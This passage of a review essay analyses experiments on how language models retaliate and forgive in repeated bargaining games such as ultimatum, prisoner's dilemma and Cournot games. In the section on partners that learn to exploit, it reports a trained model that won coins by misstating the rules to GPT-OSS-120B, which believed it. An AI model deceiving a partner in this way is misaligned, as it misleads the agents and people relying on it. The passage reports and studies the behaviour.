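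Instructions alone were less effective. The researchers gave an untrained model detailed directions for playing tit-for-tat, including what to propose when it valued an item more, less or the same as its partner did. The directions worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the item or coin games. A model may therefore reciprocate when it only has to copy a move, but fail when it has to work out which proposal counts as cooperation.

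### Partners that learn to exploit a model

Another test in the coin game shows what can happen when a model does not retaliate effectively. The researchers trained a small model to earn as much as possible against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, which stayed fixed during training. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to take advantage of its opponent, and the gap in their earnings then widened.

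One of its methods was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors against rock, for example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In a published exchange, it used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying. The outcome was the same as yielding, but the model seems to have been deceived rather than to have chosen to give in. The only agent trained against GPT-5 Nano exploited it in a similar way. The researchers set both larger models to low reasoning, so the models may be harder to fool at higher settings.

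When the researchers instead trained a model against a fixed agent that had learned reciprocity through Advantage Alignment, the new model learned to cooperate. It played enough games to learn that retaliation made greed unprofitable. A partner that is not being trained would have to infer this from the few rounds in its prompt.

These results may not hold in the Nash demand game, where an agent loses points by retaliating instead of gaining them. The proportional rule also helps agents learn, because it gives them some payoff in every round.

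### What happens after a failed round

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, used a stricter rule. Two agents bought resources such as wood and stone from a shared stock to complete projects that only they knew about. In each of four rounds, each agent sent up to five messages, and then both submitted their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the stock, both earned nothing. Each then saw what the other had tried to buy.

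The experiment covered 720 games between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, including games between copies of the same model. The agents overdrew the stock in 15.7 per cent of rounds. The rate was 24.7 per cent when their interests conflicted most and 6.9 per cent when both could achieve their best results at once.

After an overdraw, the agents earned something in 83.3 per cent of the following rounds, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the agents learned from the failure. Across all rounds, 84.3 per cent avoided an overdraw, but this is a poor baseline because overdraws were concentrated in certain pairings and in the games with the most conflict. If each pairing had kept a constant failure rate at each level of conflict, about 23 per cent of the rounds after an overdraw would have failed again, but only about 17 per cent earned nothing. This suggests some adjustment, though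 part of the difference may arise because agents know least about each other in the first round. The 83.3 per cent figure also doesn't show whether one agent gave way, both asked for less, or they found a better plan.

Copies of the same model avoided an overdraw in 69.5 per cent of the rounds with the most conflict when they could exchange messages, but in only 21.8 per cent when they could not. Even when their interests were fully compatible, agents without messages avoided an overdraw in only 61.5 per cent of rounds. They could see each other's past purchases, but this often did not prevent another clash.

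The agents in this experiment did not know each other's projects, so they could not easily tell whether a large purchase was greedy or what the partner's project required. An ordinary Nash demand game should be easier, since both players know the size of the sum and can recognise an equal split. Yao and colleagues found that, in the games with messages, some pairs settled for equal splits even when another division would have earned them more.

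In some rounds with fully compatible interests, pairs that included Qwen avoided an overdraw but could have earned more. These pairs repeated their previous allocation in 31 of 51 such cases when both agents remembered the earlier rounds, and in only 5 of 24 when one agent's memory was wiped after each round. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a record of past rounds can encourage agents to repeat a poor division as well as help them improve it.

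Pairs of different models often clashed less than two copies of the same model. When interests conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together overdrew the stock in 10.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 30 per cent for two copies of Sonnet and 22.7 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 mini. This seems to contradict the finding by Potter and colleagues that similar models cooperate better, but differences between the games may explain it. In the dollar game, two similar agents can do well by both asking for half. Agents with different projects often need to make different claims, and two copies may insist on the same resource.

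### Predicting the next demand from a record

To respond well to a greedy partner, an agent also has to predict the partner's next demand. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested this with a modified Nash demand game over 20 units. If the demands exceed 20, the player who asked for less receives 80 per cent of its demand and the other receives nothing. Under this rule, a player loses little by resisting a greedy partner. For example, if the partner demands 12, the player receives 8 units whether it asks for 8 or 10.

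The best reply to a demand of 20 is 19, which earns 15.2 units, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar told four models how many steps of this reasoning their opponent would take and asked them for the best reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the exact answer in 49 per cent of trials. Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro did so in 84 to 88 per cent.

When the models instead saw 30 of the opponent's past demands, none gave the expected answer in more than 2.5 per cent of trials, even with the most consistent records. In a similar test based on a different game, the same models were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The models seem to have been unable to use a record of demands, but the scoring may partly explain the low results.

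The records included random variation. Under the formula Zhang and Sarkar used, an opponent whose best demand was 19 would ask for 19 only about 41 per cent of the time, and otherwise mostly for 18, 17 or 16. Against such an opponent, the expected answer of 18 would earn about 5.9 units on average, while a demand of 15 would earn about 10.5. Some of the answers that counted as wrong may therefore have been better replies to the demands in the record. The opponent's demands were also generated in advance, so the models could not influence them by punishing or forgiving.

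## Repeated ultimatum games between models

In a repeated ultimatum game, a responder who rejects a low offer loses points now but may get better offers later. Suppose it rejects 20 of 100 points. If the next offer rises to 40 instead of staying at 20, the responder recovers its loss in one round and profits from any later round at the higher offer. If every later offer is also 20, it never recovers the loss.

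When later offers rise by less, the responder needs more rounds to recover the same loss from a rejection. The last column of the table gives the discount factor at which a lasting rise just covers that loss in a game with no fixed end.

| Rise in every later offer | Later rounds needed to recover 20 points | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
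| 0 | Never | None is enough |

The value of a rejection depends on what the proposer would have offered after an acceptance. If accepting 20 would have led to an offer of 15 next time, a rejection that keeps the offer at 20 is worth 5 points a round.

A responder cannot get better offers later by rejecting one in the last round. If it still rejects, it must be acting on something besides its own points, unless it has misunderstood the game. Comparing the last round with earlier ones therefore helps to distinguish rejecting a split because it is unfair from rejecting it to get better offers.

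### Falling offers over ten rounds

In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) had 300 pairs of agents play ten rounds of the ultimatum game each, which produced 3,000 offers. The game was one of several checks on the agents' behaviour in Light Society, the paper's system for simulating large populations with language models. Each agent played a person whose age, country, job, income and other details came from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

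In single-round games, proposers offered an average of 41.0 out of 100. In ten-round games, the mean offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. Responders rejected offers more often through the middle rounds. Their rejection rate reached 19.0 per cent in round seven, then fell to about 2 per cent by the end.

In round ten, when a rejection could no longer bring a better offer, responders accepted nearly everything, even though the mean offer was well below its starting level. Responders who simply disliked small shares should have kept rejecting them. This suggests that responders had rejected earlier offers to get better ones later, provided that they knew which round was the last. Guan and colleagues do not print the prompts for this game, although their prompts for a seven-round trust game did state the number of rounds. If the agents did not know when the game would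 end, the late acceptances look more like giving in after rejections had achieved little.

Average offers fell even though some responders were rejecting them, but this does not show that the proposers learned nothing from rejection. Even in round seven, responders in about 243 of the 300 pairs accepted. If the proposers in those pairs then offered slightly less, the mean could fall even if the other 57 proposers all offered more.

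Guan and colleagues report the mean offer and rejection rate for each round, and the rejection rate for each size of offer. They do not report what proposers offered after a rejection, which would show whether the rejection affected the next offer. They also do not name the model that played this game, though they do for several of their other experiments. Someone with the full record could compare what proposers offered after a rejection with what they offered after an acceptance. The rejected and accepted offers would have to be of similar size, because a proposer who has made an unusually low offer may well offer more next time whatever the responder does.

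### What proposers did after a rejection

An older experiment does report the next offer. In November 2023, Guo (2023, *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*) had two copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play five rounds, dividing 100 dollars in each. From the second round on, both players saw all earlier choices and payoffs.

Guo asked each player to pretend to be a human with three features: payoff maximisation, strategic thinking, and either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". Neither player knew which of the last two the other had. He ran 100 games for each of the four combinations.

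| Proposer and responder | Mean offer | Change after acceptance | Change after rejection | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | 28.6 | −3.7 | +6.2 | 5.0% |
| Selfish, fair | 30.9 | −3.1 | +4.9 | 17.8% |
| Fair, selfish | 38.8 | −1.6 | +4.0 | 0.6% |
| Fair, fair | 40.3 | −0.8 | +7.6 | 4.4% |

Proposers in all four groups lowered their offers after an acceptance and raised them after a rejection. The third row's figure for rejected offers is unreliable because it is based on about three rejections. The figures in the other rows may overstate the effect of rejection, since responders mostly rejected low offers, which had more room to rise.

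Fair and selfish proposers both offered more to fair responders than to selfish ones. This is a clearer sign that proposers learned from their partners, because they could tell a responder's type only from its answers. The difference was 2.4 dollars a round for selfish proposers and 1.5 dollars for fair ones. Offers to selfish responders drifted down throughout the game, while offers to fair responders stopped falling after round three.

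Offers in Light Society could keep falling even if its proposers did respond to rejection. With fair responders, Guo's selfish proposers cut their offers by 3.1 after each acceptance and raised them by 4.9 after each rejection. If Light Society's proposers did the same, their average offer would fall unless responders rejected at least 38 per cent of offers, twice the peak rate in Light Society. It is unknown whether its proposers adjusted their offers by similar amounts.

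### Whether the rejections paid

Guo's responders hardly ever rejected an offer in the first round (twice in 400 games) or the last (once). They rejected offers most often in round three (72 of roughly 139 rejections). In all 72 cases, the responder's written reasoning mentioned the hope of better offers later, and in about 80 per cent it also mentioned that offers had been getting worse.

Responders who accepted 30 dollars or less gave different reasons as the game went on. In the first two rounds, about two-thirds expected offers to improve without a rejection. In the last two, around 80 per cent mentioned that few rounds remained. Guo concludes that by round three the responders had seen two rounds of declining offers and still had two rounds left to benefit from a rejection. GPT-4 itself sorted these statements into categories, and Guo checked a sample by hand. The stated reasons may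 also be justifications rather than what led the responders to accept.

A rejection in round three usually came too late to increase the responder's total. When fair responders faced selfish proposers, the next offer rose by 4.9 dollars after a rejection and fell by 3.1 after an acceptance, a difference of about 8 dollars. If that difference lasted, rejecting an offer in round three would bring the responder about 16 dollars more over the two remaining rounds, so it would increase the total only if the rejected offer was below 16. The corresponding limit was 32 dollars in round one, 24 in round two and 8 in round four.

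The responders seem to have rejected offers above those limits. Guo's regression implies that, in round three, a fair responder was about equally likely to accept or reject an offer of 22 or 23 from a selfish proposer. Over the whole game, fair responders gained 2.4 dollars a round from better offers, but they also rejected many more offers than selfish responders did. They earned more overall only if the offers they rejected averaged less than about 19 dollars, which seems unlikely. They may have earned more against fair proposers, but that result depends on only about 22 rejections.

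These agents made proposers more generous by rejecting offers, but probably still lost money. A responder with ten rounds would have had more time to recover the loss, but only if it rejected early. The responders in Light Society rejected most often in round seven of ten, which left three rounds to recover.

### The comparison with people

Guan and colleagues describe the course of their ten-round game as consistent with repeated ultimatum experiments on people, but they cite no such experiment for this. The two human studies they cite in that passage, by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) and by Henrich and colleagues (2001), support a different claim, that people commonly offer 40 to 50 per cent in a single round. The agents' single-round average of 41.0 fits that range. The paper gives no human figures to compare with the decline over ten rounds or the peak in round seven.

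Other work gives reasons to doubt the resemblance. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that about half of human responders reject offers below 30 per cent, although the rate varies greatly between cultures. The mean offer in round ten of Light Society was 26.9, yet only about 2 per cent of responders rejected. But people might also reject less often in a known last round with a familiar partner than in a one-time game, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

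Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, describe the opposite trend in people. Proposers move closer to a fair split over several rounds because they expect low offers to fail. The two papers can both be right about how human-like play changes over time only if the change depends on the details of the game.

Guo mostly compares his results with averages from human experiments. His fair proposers offered about 40 per cent, which matches the average in a review of 37 papers. His fair responders rejected 17.8 per cent of offers from selfish proposers, close to the 16 per cent he gives for people. (His text calls this an acceptance rate, evidently by mistake.) Different behaviour can produce similar averages, and only one of his four combinations of proposer and responder produced that rejection rate.

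### Strategies written in advance

Sreedhar and Chilton ran five-round games over one dollar with GPT-3.5 and the same version of GPT-4 that Guo used. They had the models write strategies first and then play by them. In one arrangement, a single model wrote both players' strategies and all five rounds in one go. In the other, two agents exchanged offers and answers, and each had a greedy or fair personality that the other could not see.

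They then judged whether each game was consistent with human experiments. Among other things, they expected proposers to raise their offers slightly after a rejection, and responders to become willing to accept less if they had accepted nothing so far. With separate GPT-4 agents, 87.5 per cent of the 40 games passed, compared with 50 per cent when a single GPT-4 wrote both sides. The corresponding figures for GPT-3.5 were 82.5 and 42.5 per cent.

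The gap was widest for two greedy players, where separate GPT-4 agents passed in 80 per cent of games and the single model in 10 per cent. Many of the failures came from strategies that did not cover every situation. One greedy proposer planned to offer 10 cents and add 5 after each rejection, but had no plan for what to do if the responder accepted. When one model wrote both sides, it also had no second agent to punish or persuade, so those games were more like written stories than real bargaining.

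A pass in this test means the players moved in the expected directions. Sreedhar and Chilton give no average offers or rejection rates by round, so their results cannot confirm either Guo's peak in round three or the decline in Light Society. In one published game, though, the proposer did lower its offer after repeated acceptances. Playing a fair character, it planned to offer 50 cents, drop to 40 if the responder accepted several times in a row, and add 10 cents after any rejection. The responder, whose threshold was 40 cents, accepted 50 cents three times and then 40 cents twice. If it had rejected the first offer of 40 cents, it would have given up that money to raise the offer by 10 cents in the one remaining round.

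In some experiments described as multi-round ultimatum games, rejection is hardly a punishment. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), two agents haggled over a single sum of 10 dollars for up to five rounds, and the game ended as soon as the responder accepted. A responder who rejected 2 dollars in round one lost nothing if it got at least 2 dollars later, and only a rejection in round five destroyed the sum. The high rates of eventual agreement, such as 93.7 per cent between two greedy agents, are therefore little evidence of how willing agents are to give up money to punish each other.

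### One round, with no assigned personality

Testing whether repetition makes a model reject more offers requires knowing what it would reject in a single-round game. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) provide this baseline in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* for six models without assigned personalities. They asked each model, in separate prompts, how much it would offer and the smallest share it would accept. They varied the stake from $10 to $10,000 and whether the proposer and the responder were human or AI. When a player was human, the model advised that player. They ran each combination about 50 times, and the table averages over all combinations.

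| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The 20 per cent offer in this section's opening example would meet the average standard of the first four models but not of the other two. GPT-5 mini behaved almost like the purely self-interested player of economic theory in both roles. The two smallest models offered more than half on average, which people rarely do.

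Larger stakes usually made proposers less generous. For every tenfold increase in the stake, the average offer fell by about 5 percentage points for the DeepSeek and Mistral models, 9 for the larger Llama and 13 for the smaller one. It rose by almost 6 points for Gemma and did not change for GPT-5 mini. The minimum share responders would accept also fell with the stake for three models, but when the larger Llama played for itself against another AI, its fitted minimum rose from about 2 per cent of 10 dollars to roughly half of 10,000 dollars.

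Offers also depended on the type of opponent. The DeepSeek model offered about 27 points more to a human responder than to an AI, while Gemma offered about 24 points less. The larger Llama offered an AI opponent almost everything when it played for itself, but only about a fifth when it advised a human. In an experiment on repeated play, changing a few words about who is playing could therefore lead the same model to make a very different opening offer. This variation also makes it hard to compare these models with the Anthropic models in Affonso's ultimatum game, which proposed to keep 50 to 60 per cent.

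On average, all six models offered more than the minimum they would have accepted. In their written reasons, they often described rejection as the main danger and a larger offer as a way to avoid it. This caution may help explain why offers decline in repeated games. A proposer that starts high because its partner's limit is unknown can lower its offer each time the partner accepts.

These are stated minimum shares, and a model might respond differently to an actual offer. Tit-for-tat also appears in some of the written reasons, although it makes no sense in a single round. So even this baseline may include some rejections based on advice about repeated games.

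### Rejection that follows from instructions

In all three repeated experiments, the prompts told the agents what sort of person to be, so it is hard to know how much of the punishment was the model's own tendency. In Guo's games, the fair and selfish responders were both GPT-4, with one phrase of the prompt changed. The offer that a responder was equally likely to accept or reject was about 11 dollars higher for the fair version.

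The selfish responders are better evidence that rejection can be a bargaining move, because their prompt contained no concern for fairness. They still rejected 5 per cent of the offers from selfish proposers. After a rejection, the next offer they received was about 10 dollars higher than it would have been after an average acceptance, so a responder who rejected 15 dollars would have come out ahead after two rounds. However, their prompt did ask for strategic thinking.

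The profiles in Light Society described demographic facts and did not tell the agents to value fairness. The agents' rejections depended on the model's predictions of how a person with that background would act. A profile influences play less directly than an instruction to be fair, but the results still don't show how the model plays without one.

Personality instructions strongly affect offers across many models. In *When artificial minds negotiate* (2026), Ferraz, Olah and colleagues gave 17 open models personalities at five levels of selfishness and collected about 400,000 decisions. Fair offers fell steadily as the assigned selfishness rose. Yadav and colleagues, however, found that agents almost always chose strategies in line with their assigned greed or selflessness but ended up with less extreme divisions than those roles implied. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences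 moderates the agents' behaviour.

A model may also reproduce what it has read about this particular game. In the published version of their study, Sreedhar and Chilton note that they never explained the rules, because both models could work them out from the game's name. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested how induced emotions affect whether models accept or reject unfair offers. It suggests that models may match human results because their training data contains many descriptions of such experiments.

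GPT-5 mini, with no assigned personality, would be a useful subject for a repeated game because it accepts almost any positive offer in a single round. If it rejected an offer of 20 points in round three, a dislike of unfairness could hardly be the reason. The rejection would have to be an error or an attempt to raise later offers, and the proposer's next few offers would show whether such an attempt worked.

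## Scripted-partner tests of what follows a defection

When two models play each other, each responds to the other, so it is often hard to tell which changed course first. Experimenters who use a scripted partner decide in advance when it will defect and whether it will cooperate again, so they can treat a later change in the model's play as a response to the partner. Most of these experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

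### One defection followed by cooperation

In their 2023 preprint, Akata and colleagues had three OpenAI models play 1,224 ten-round games with two options per player. The games included versions of the prisoner's dilemma, games in which one option is plainly best for both players, and games in which the players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. For the 2025 version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they added Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 scored highest in every family of games, including the prisoner's dilemma, which they then examined more closely.

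In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 8 points each and two defectors earn 5 each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 10 and leaves the other with nothing. The models knew the game would last ten rounds. They played against three scripts: one always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. The table shows how many times each model defected.

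| Model | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects once | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 cooperated in round one while its partner defected, then defected in all nine remaining rounds, although its partner cooperated in every one of them. The older text-davinci-003 defected once and returned to cooperating after it saw its partner cooperate, as a tit-for-tat player would. But it also defected nine times against a partner that had never defected, so tit-for-tat does not describe its play in general. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected, even against a partner that always did, so their cooperation after a single defection is weak evidence of forgiveness.

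The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's answers, to zero. Repeating a game would have produced much the same moves, so each cell in the table is effectively a single observation. To check whether GPT-4's result depended on the particular prompt, they changed the order and names of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, lengthened the game, and added cover stories and explicit goals. GPT-4 still almost always failed to resume cooperating, except in two of the versions that paid in coins, where joint cooperation was more common.

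These are old models, and GPT-4's behaviour should not be treated as typical of current ones. For example, Affonso's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, pooled over many partners, look closer to tit-for-tat.

### Grudge or exploitation

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving", but their script cannot distinguish a player that is still punishing an offence from one that keeps defecting because its partner lets it profit. A calculation with the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why. Suppose the partner defects in round one while the model cooperates, so the model starts with nothing. The table gives the model's total after ten rounds, depending on the rule the partner follows from round two.

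| Model's play from round two | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in every round | 45 | 13 |
| Defects in round two, then cooperates | 29 | 26 |
| Cooperates in every round | 27 | 27 |

Against a partner that always cooperates, the model earns 5 points in each of nine rounds by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A tit-for-tat partner also cooperates in round two, because it copies the model's first move. If the model defects from round two onward, it earns 5 points in that round and 1 point in each of the last eight. Permanent defection is therefore the most profitable of the three responses against the partner that always cooperates and the least profitable against tit-for-tat.

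The model is not told whether its partner retaliates or never does. If those are the only two possibilities, defecting for the rest of the game earns more points on average than forgiving immediately when the chance of a partner that never retaliates is above 7/16, or about 44 per cent. A player interested only in points could do better by defecting in rounds two and three, then responding to the partner's round-three move. If the partner retaliates, the player can return to cooperation in round four and finish with 24 points, three fewer than if it had forgiven immediately. If the partner cooperates, the player can keep defecting and finish with 45.

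A player with a grudge and one looking for profit would behave alike against the script that defects once, and would differ only against a partner that retaliates. On the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used, GPT-4 earned 90 points by never forgiving, whereas immediate forgiveness would have earned it 72. If the partner had switched to tit-for-tat after its defection, never forgiving would have earned GPT-4 only 50 points, and forgiving would still have earned it 72.

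Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, although it could have earned 100 points instead of 80 by defecting. The other partner's first-round defection therefore triggered GPT-4's later ones, which suggests a grudge or at least a grim-trigger rule. Yet when the researchers told GPT-4 beforehand that this partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it took the most profitable course and defected in every round, including the first.

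Another change to the prompt had the opposite effect. Following the human experiments of Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and GPT-4 started cooperating again in round three. The partner had already cooperated in round two, so GPT-4 forgave the defection after the partner had resumed cooperating. This result makes it difficult to explain GPT-4's usual defection as pure exploitation, because a partner that makes mistakes is as easy to exploit as one that defected on purpose.

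GPT-4 does not seem to have reasoned by backward induction from the known last round, although that would be another defence of its play. It cooperated for ten rounds with a copy of itself, and Akata and colleagues found that it did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the chance of another round.

The Nash demand game would make a grudge easier to recognise. If a partner demanded 60 of 100 points once and 50 from then on, a model that kept demanding 60 would earn nothing. It could not be acting for profit unless it expected the partner to lower its demand to 40.

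### Insisting on the better share

Another game in the same experiments, the Battle of the Sexes, is closer to dividing a sum. If both players choose the same option, one earns 10 points and the other earns 7, and the option determines who gets more. If they choose different options, both earn nothing. The game resembles a Nash demand game over 17 points in which players can demand only 10 or 7, except that they also earn nothing if both demand 7.

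Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a script that alternated between the option that gave GPT-4 more points and the option that gave the script more. GPT-4 chose the first option in every round, so it earned 10 points in five rounds and nothing in the other five. Alternating with the script would have earned it 85 points instead of 50. When asked to predict the script's next choice, GPT-4 was right from round five onwards, but its own choices did not change.

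GPT-4 began to take turns from round five when the prompt asked it to make a prediction before choosing a move, a method the researchers call social chain of thought. But the method also made GPT-4 give in more often to a partner that always insisted on its own favourite. GPT-4 played this partner from two positions, which had the same payoffs and differed only in whether the letter J or F stood for GPT-4's favourite. With the prediction step, it accepted the smaller share in nine rounds out of ten in one position and in all ten in the other. Without that step, it did so in six rounds in the first position and in none in the second, so the label may have affected whether GPT-4 yielded or held out.

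In another experiment, 195 people played both games against GPT-4, some with the prediction step and some without. The step raised people's scores in the Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made joint cooperation slightly more common but did not change people's scores.

### Partners that defect at random

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) found much more forgiving behaviour in some models of about the same age. They tested Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The partner cooperated with a fixed probability in each round, whatever the model did. They varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games at each setting. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the record of play, and the models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

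When the partner defected less than 30 per cent of the time, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving and seldom retaliated. As partners became less hostile, Llama 2 switched abruptly from almost always defecting to almost always cooperating, while GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. Llama 3 behaved more like GPT-4 had, cooperating almost always with a partner that never defected but in less than 30 per cent of rounds with any partner that sometimes did. Of the standard strategies the researchers compared with Llama 3's play, grim trigger fitted best at every level of hostility.

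Their forgiveness score rises when a model cooperates after its partner has defected, and falls when the model keeps defecting against a partner that has gone back to cooperating. It therefore combines forgiveness before and after the partner resumes cooperating. Since Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated against mostly cooperative partners, much of their behavior was leniency, as Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber use the term. No model was at once unlikely to defect first, quick to retaliate and ready to forgive, the combination that makes tit-for-tat successful.

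The difference from GPT-4's result may come partly from the models, but the two experiments also differed in almost every other respect.

| | Akata and colleagues | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's defections | In round one only | At random throughout the game |
| Rounds | 10 | 100 |
| Names of the options | F and J | "Cooperate" and "Defect" |
| Record shown | Every past round | The last ten rounds |
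| Answer requested | One letter | A move, followed by a reason |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.7 |

Llama 2 70B's results in the two studies show how much the design can matter. In Akata and colleagues' study, it never defected in ten rounds with a partner that always defected. In Fontana and colleagues' study, it settled into constant defection against the same kind of partner after five to ten rounds. Part of the explanation may be that ten rounds were too few to show the change.

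The timing of the defections also matters. A defection in the first round is the only evidence a model has about its partner when it makes its second move. If a partner cooperates four times out of five and defects at irregular intervals, each defection looks more like an accident. GPT-4 also became more forgiving when the prompt suggested that defections might be accidental. The option names may also have affected the results, since a model may choose "Cooperate" more often than "Defect" regardless of the payoffs.

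The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and its running totals covered only those rounds. A model following a rule to punish one defection for ever would therefore have no record of it after ten rounds without another. But even when a partner cooperates 90 per cent of the time, the last ten rounds contain at least one defection about 65 per cent of the time. Llama 3 may have been applying a rule such as defecting whenever the record includes a recent defection, which would look much like grim trigger in these games.

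The researchers limited the record of past rounds because Llama 2 behaved unexpectedly when its prompt contained the whole game. Against a partner that always defected, it began to defect as expected, then drifted back towards cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50. The model is more likely to have made poor use of the long prompt than to have become generous, since its partner had given it no reason to resume cooperating.

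A model also loses points by forgiving a random partner. If the partner cooperates 80 per cent of the time whatever the model does, a model that always cooperates averages 2.4 points a round, and one that always defects averages 4.2. Because the partner cannot retaliate, Fontana and colleagues could show only whether a model would go on cooperating when that lowered its score, not whether it would forgive in order to restore cooperation.

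### Partners that change strategy in mid-game

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested a much wider range of partners by entering language models in a tournament against 240 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Many of these strategies came from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod began in 1980. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, and each pairing played 20 times. The prompt named the game and used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

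The researchers changed the partner's strategy partway through the game to see how models respond to a betrayal. When a cooperative partner switched to defection, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered. When a cooperative partner began to mix cooperation with defection, the rate fluctuated by about 5 per cent, with the swings gradually shrinking.

Singh and colleagues describe the slow recovery as the models regaining a balanced response. But if the partner kept defecting, a model that returned to cooperation earned 0 points a round instead of 1. Returning to cooperation would count as immediate forgiveness, since the partner had not resumed cooperating, but it could also mean that the models failed to recognise a permanent change. Testing whether a model forgives a reformed partner requires a partner that switches from defection to cooperation. The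 researchers included this switch among their conditions but do not discuss what the models did after it.

The paper's comparison of models with people is too inconsistent to support a conclusion. According to its table, the best model needed 3.7 rounds to adjust to a switch and ten human participants needed 5.4. But according to the introduction, models adapt worse than people, while according to the abstract, they rival or surpass people. The text also says that people cooperated more after the switch, but the table gives 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model.

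The table's payoff and cooperation figures also seem inconsistent. A player that cooperates in 66.8 per cent of rounds can average at most 3.66 points a round, even if its partner always cooperates, but the table gives the model 4.01. Unless the two columns cover different rounds, one of these figures must be wrong. The tournament is useful here mainly for its design, because a mid-game change of strategy can test both retaliation and forgiveness after cooperation is established.

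### A betrayal followed by a concession

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, scripted a betrayal and a subsequent concession in a game with a continuous range of moves. Two agents based on Google's Gemini Pro played a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each agent earned its own quantity × (15 − total quantity). As in the Nash demand game, a player can take more at its partner's expense. But taking too much gradually reduces both players' earnings, whereas in the Nash demand game it leaves both with nothing.

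| Agent's quantity | Partner's quantity | Agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 3.75 | 5.625 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 5.625 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| 3.75 | 2.5 | 32.8 | 21.9 |

The agents each began with a quantity of 5, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. One lowered its quantity to 4 in round two, the other followed, and by round five both had reached 3.75, where their joint earnings are highest. In round six, the experimenters set the partner's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable defection against an agent choosing 3.75. The agent responded with 5. In round seven, they cut the partner's quantity to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75.

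This looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness, and the forgiveness came only after the partner had made a concession that lost it points. The agent also did not exploit that concession. When the partner produced 2.5, the agent could have earned 39.1 points by producing 6.25, but it produced 3.75 and earned 32.8.

It is less clear that the agent was retaliating, because its response also raised its own earnings. Against a partner whose quantity was 5.625, the agent raised its own quantity from 3.75 to 5, which increased its earnings from 21.1 to 21.9 and cut the partner's by 7 points. An agent with no wish to punish would have chosen nearly the same quantity, about 4.7.

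The evidence is one published trajectory for two players, and Yao, Chen and Zhang do not state how many times they ran the test. They also list the agent's responses under the same rounds as the partner's moves, although the players were supposed to choose simultaneously. Either the responses came a round later or the agent saw the partner's quantity before choosing its own.

The researchers interpret the episode using an equation with two parameters, the agent's concern for the partner's earnings, which they call trust, and its dislike of a gap between their quantities. They conclude that trust fell to zero after the betrayal and came back after the concession. But one move cannot determine two parameters. A quantity of 5 would also fit an agent that doesn't care about the gap and slightly wants to reduce the partner's earnings. The values they give for the agent's return also satisfy the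 equation only if the partner had produced 3.75, but it had produced 2.5.

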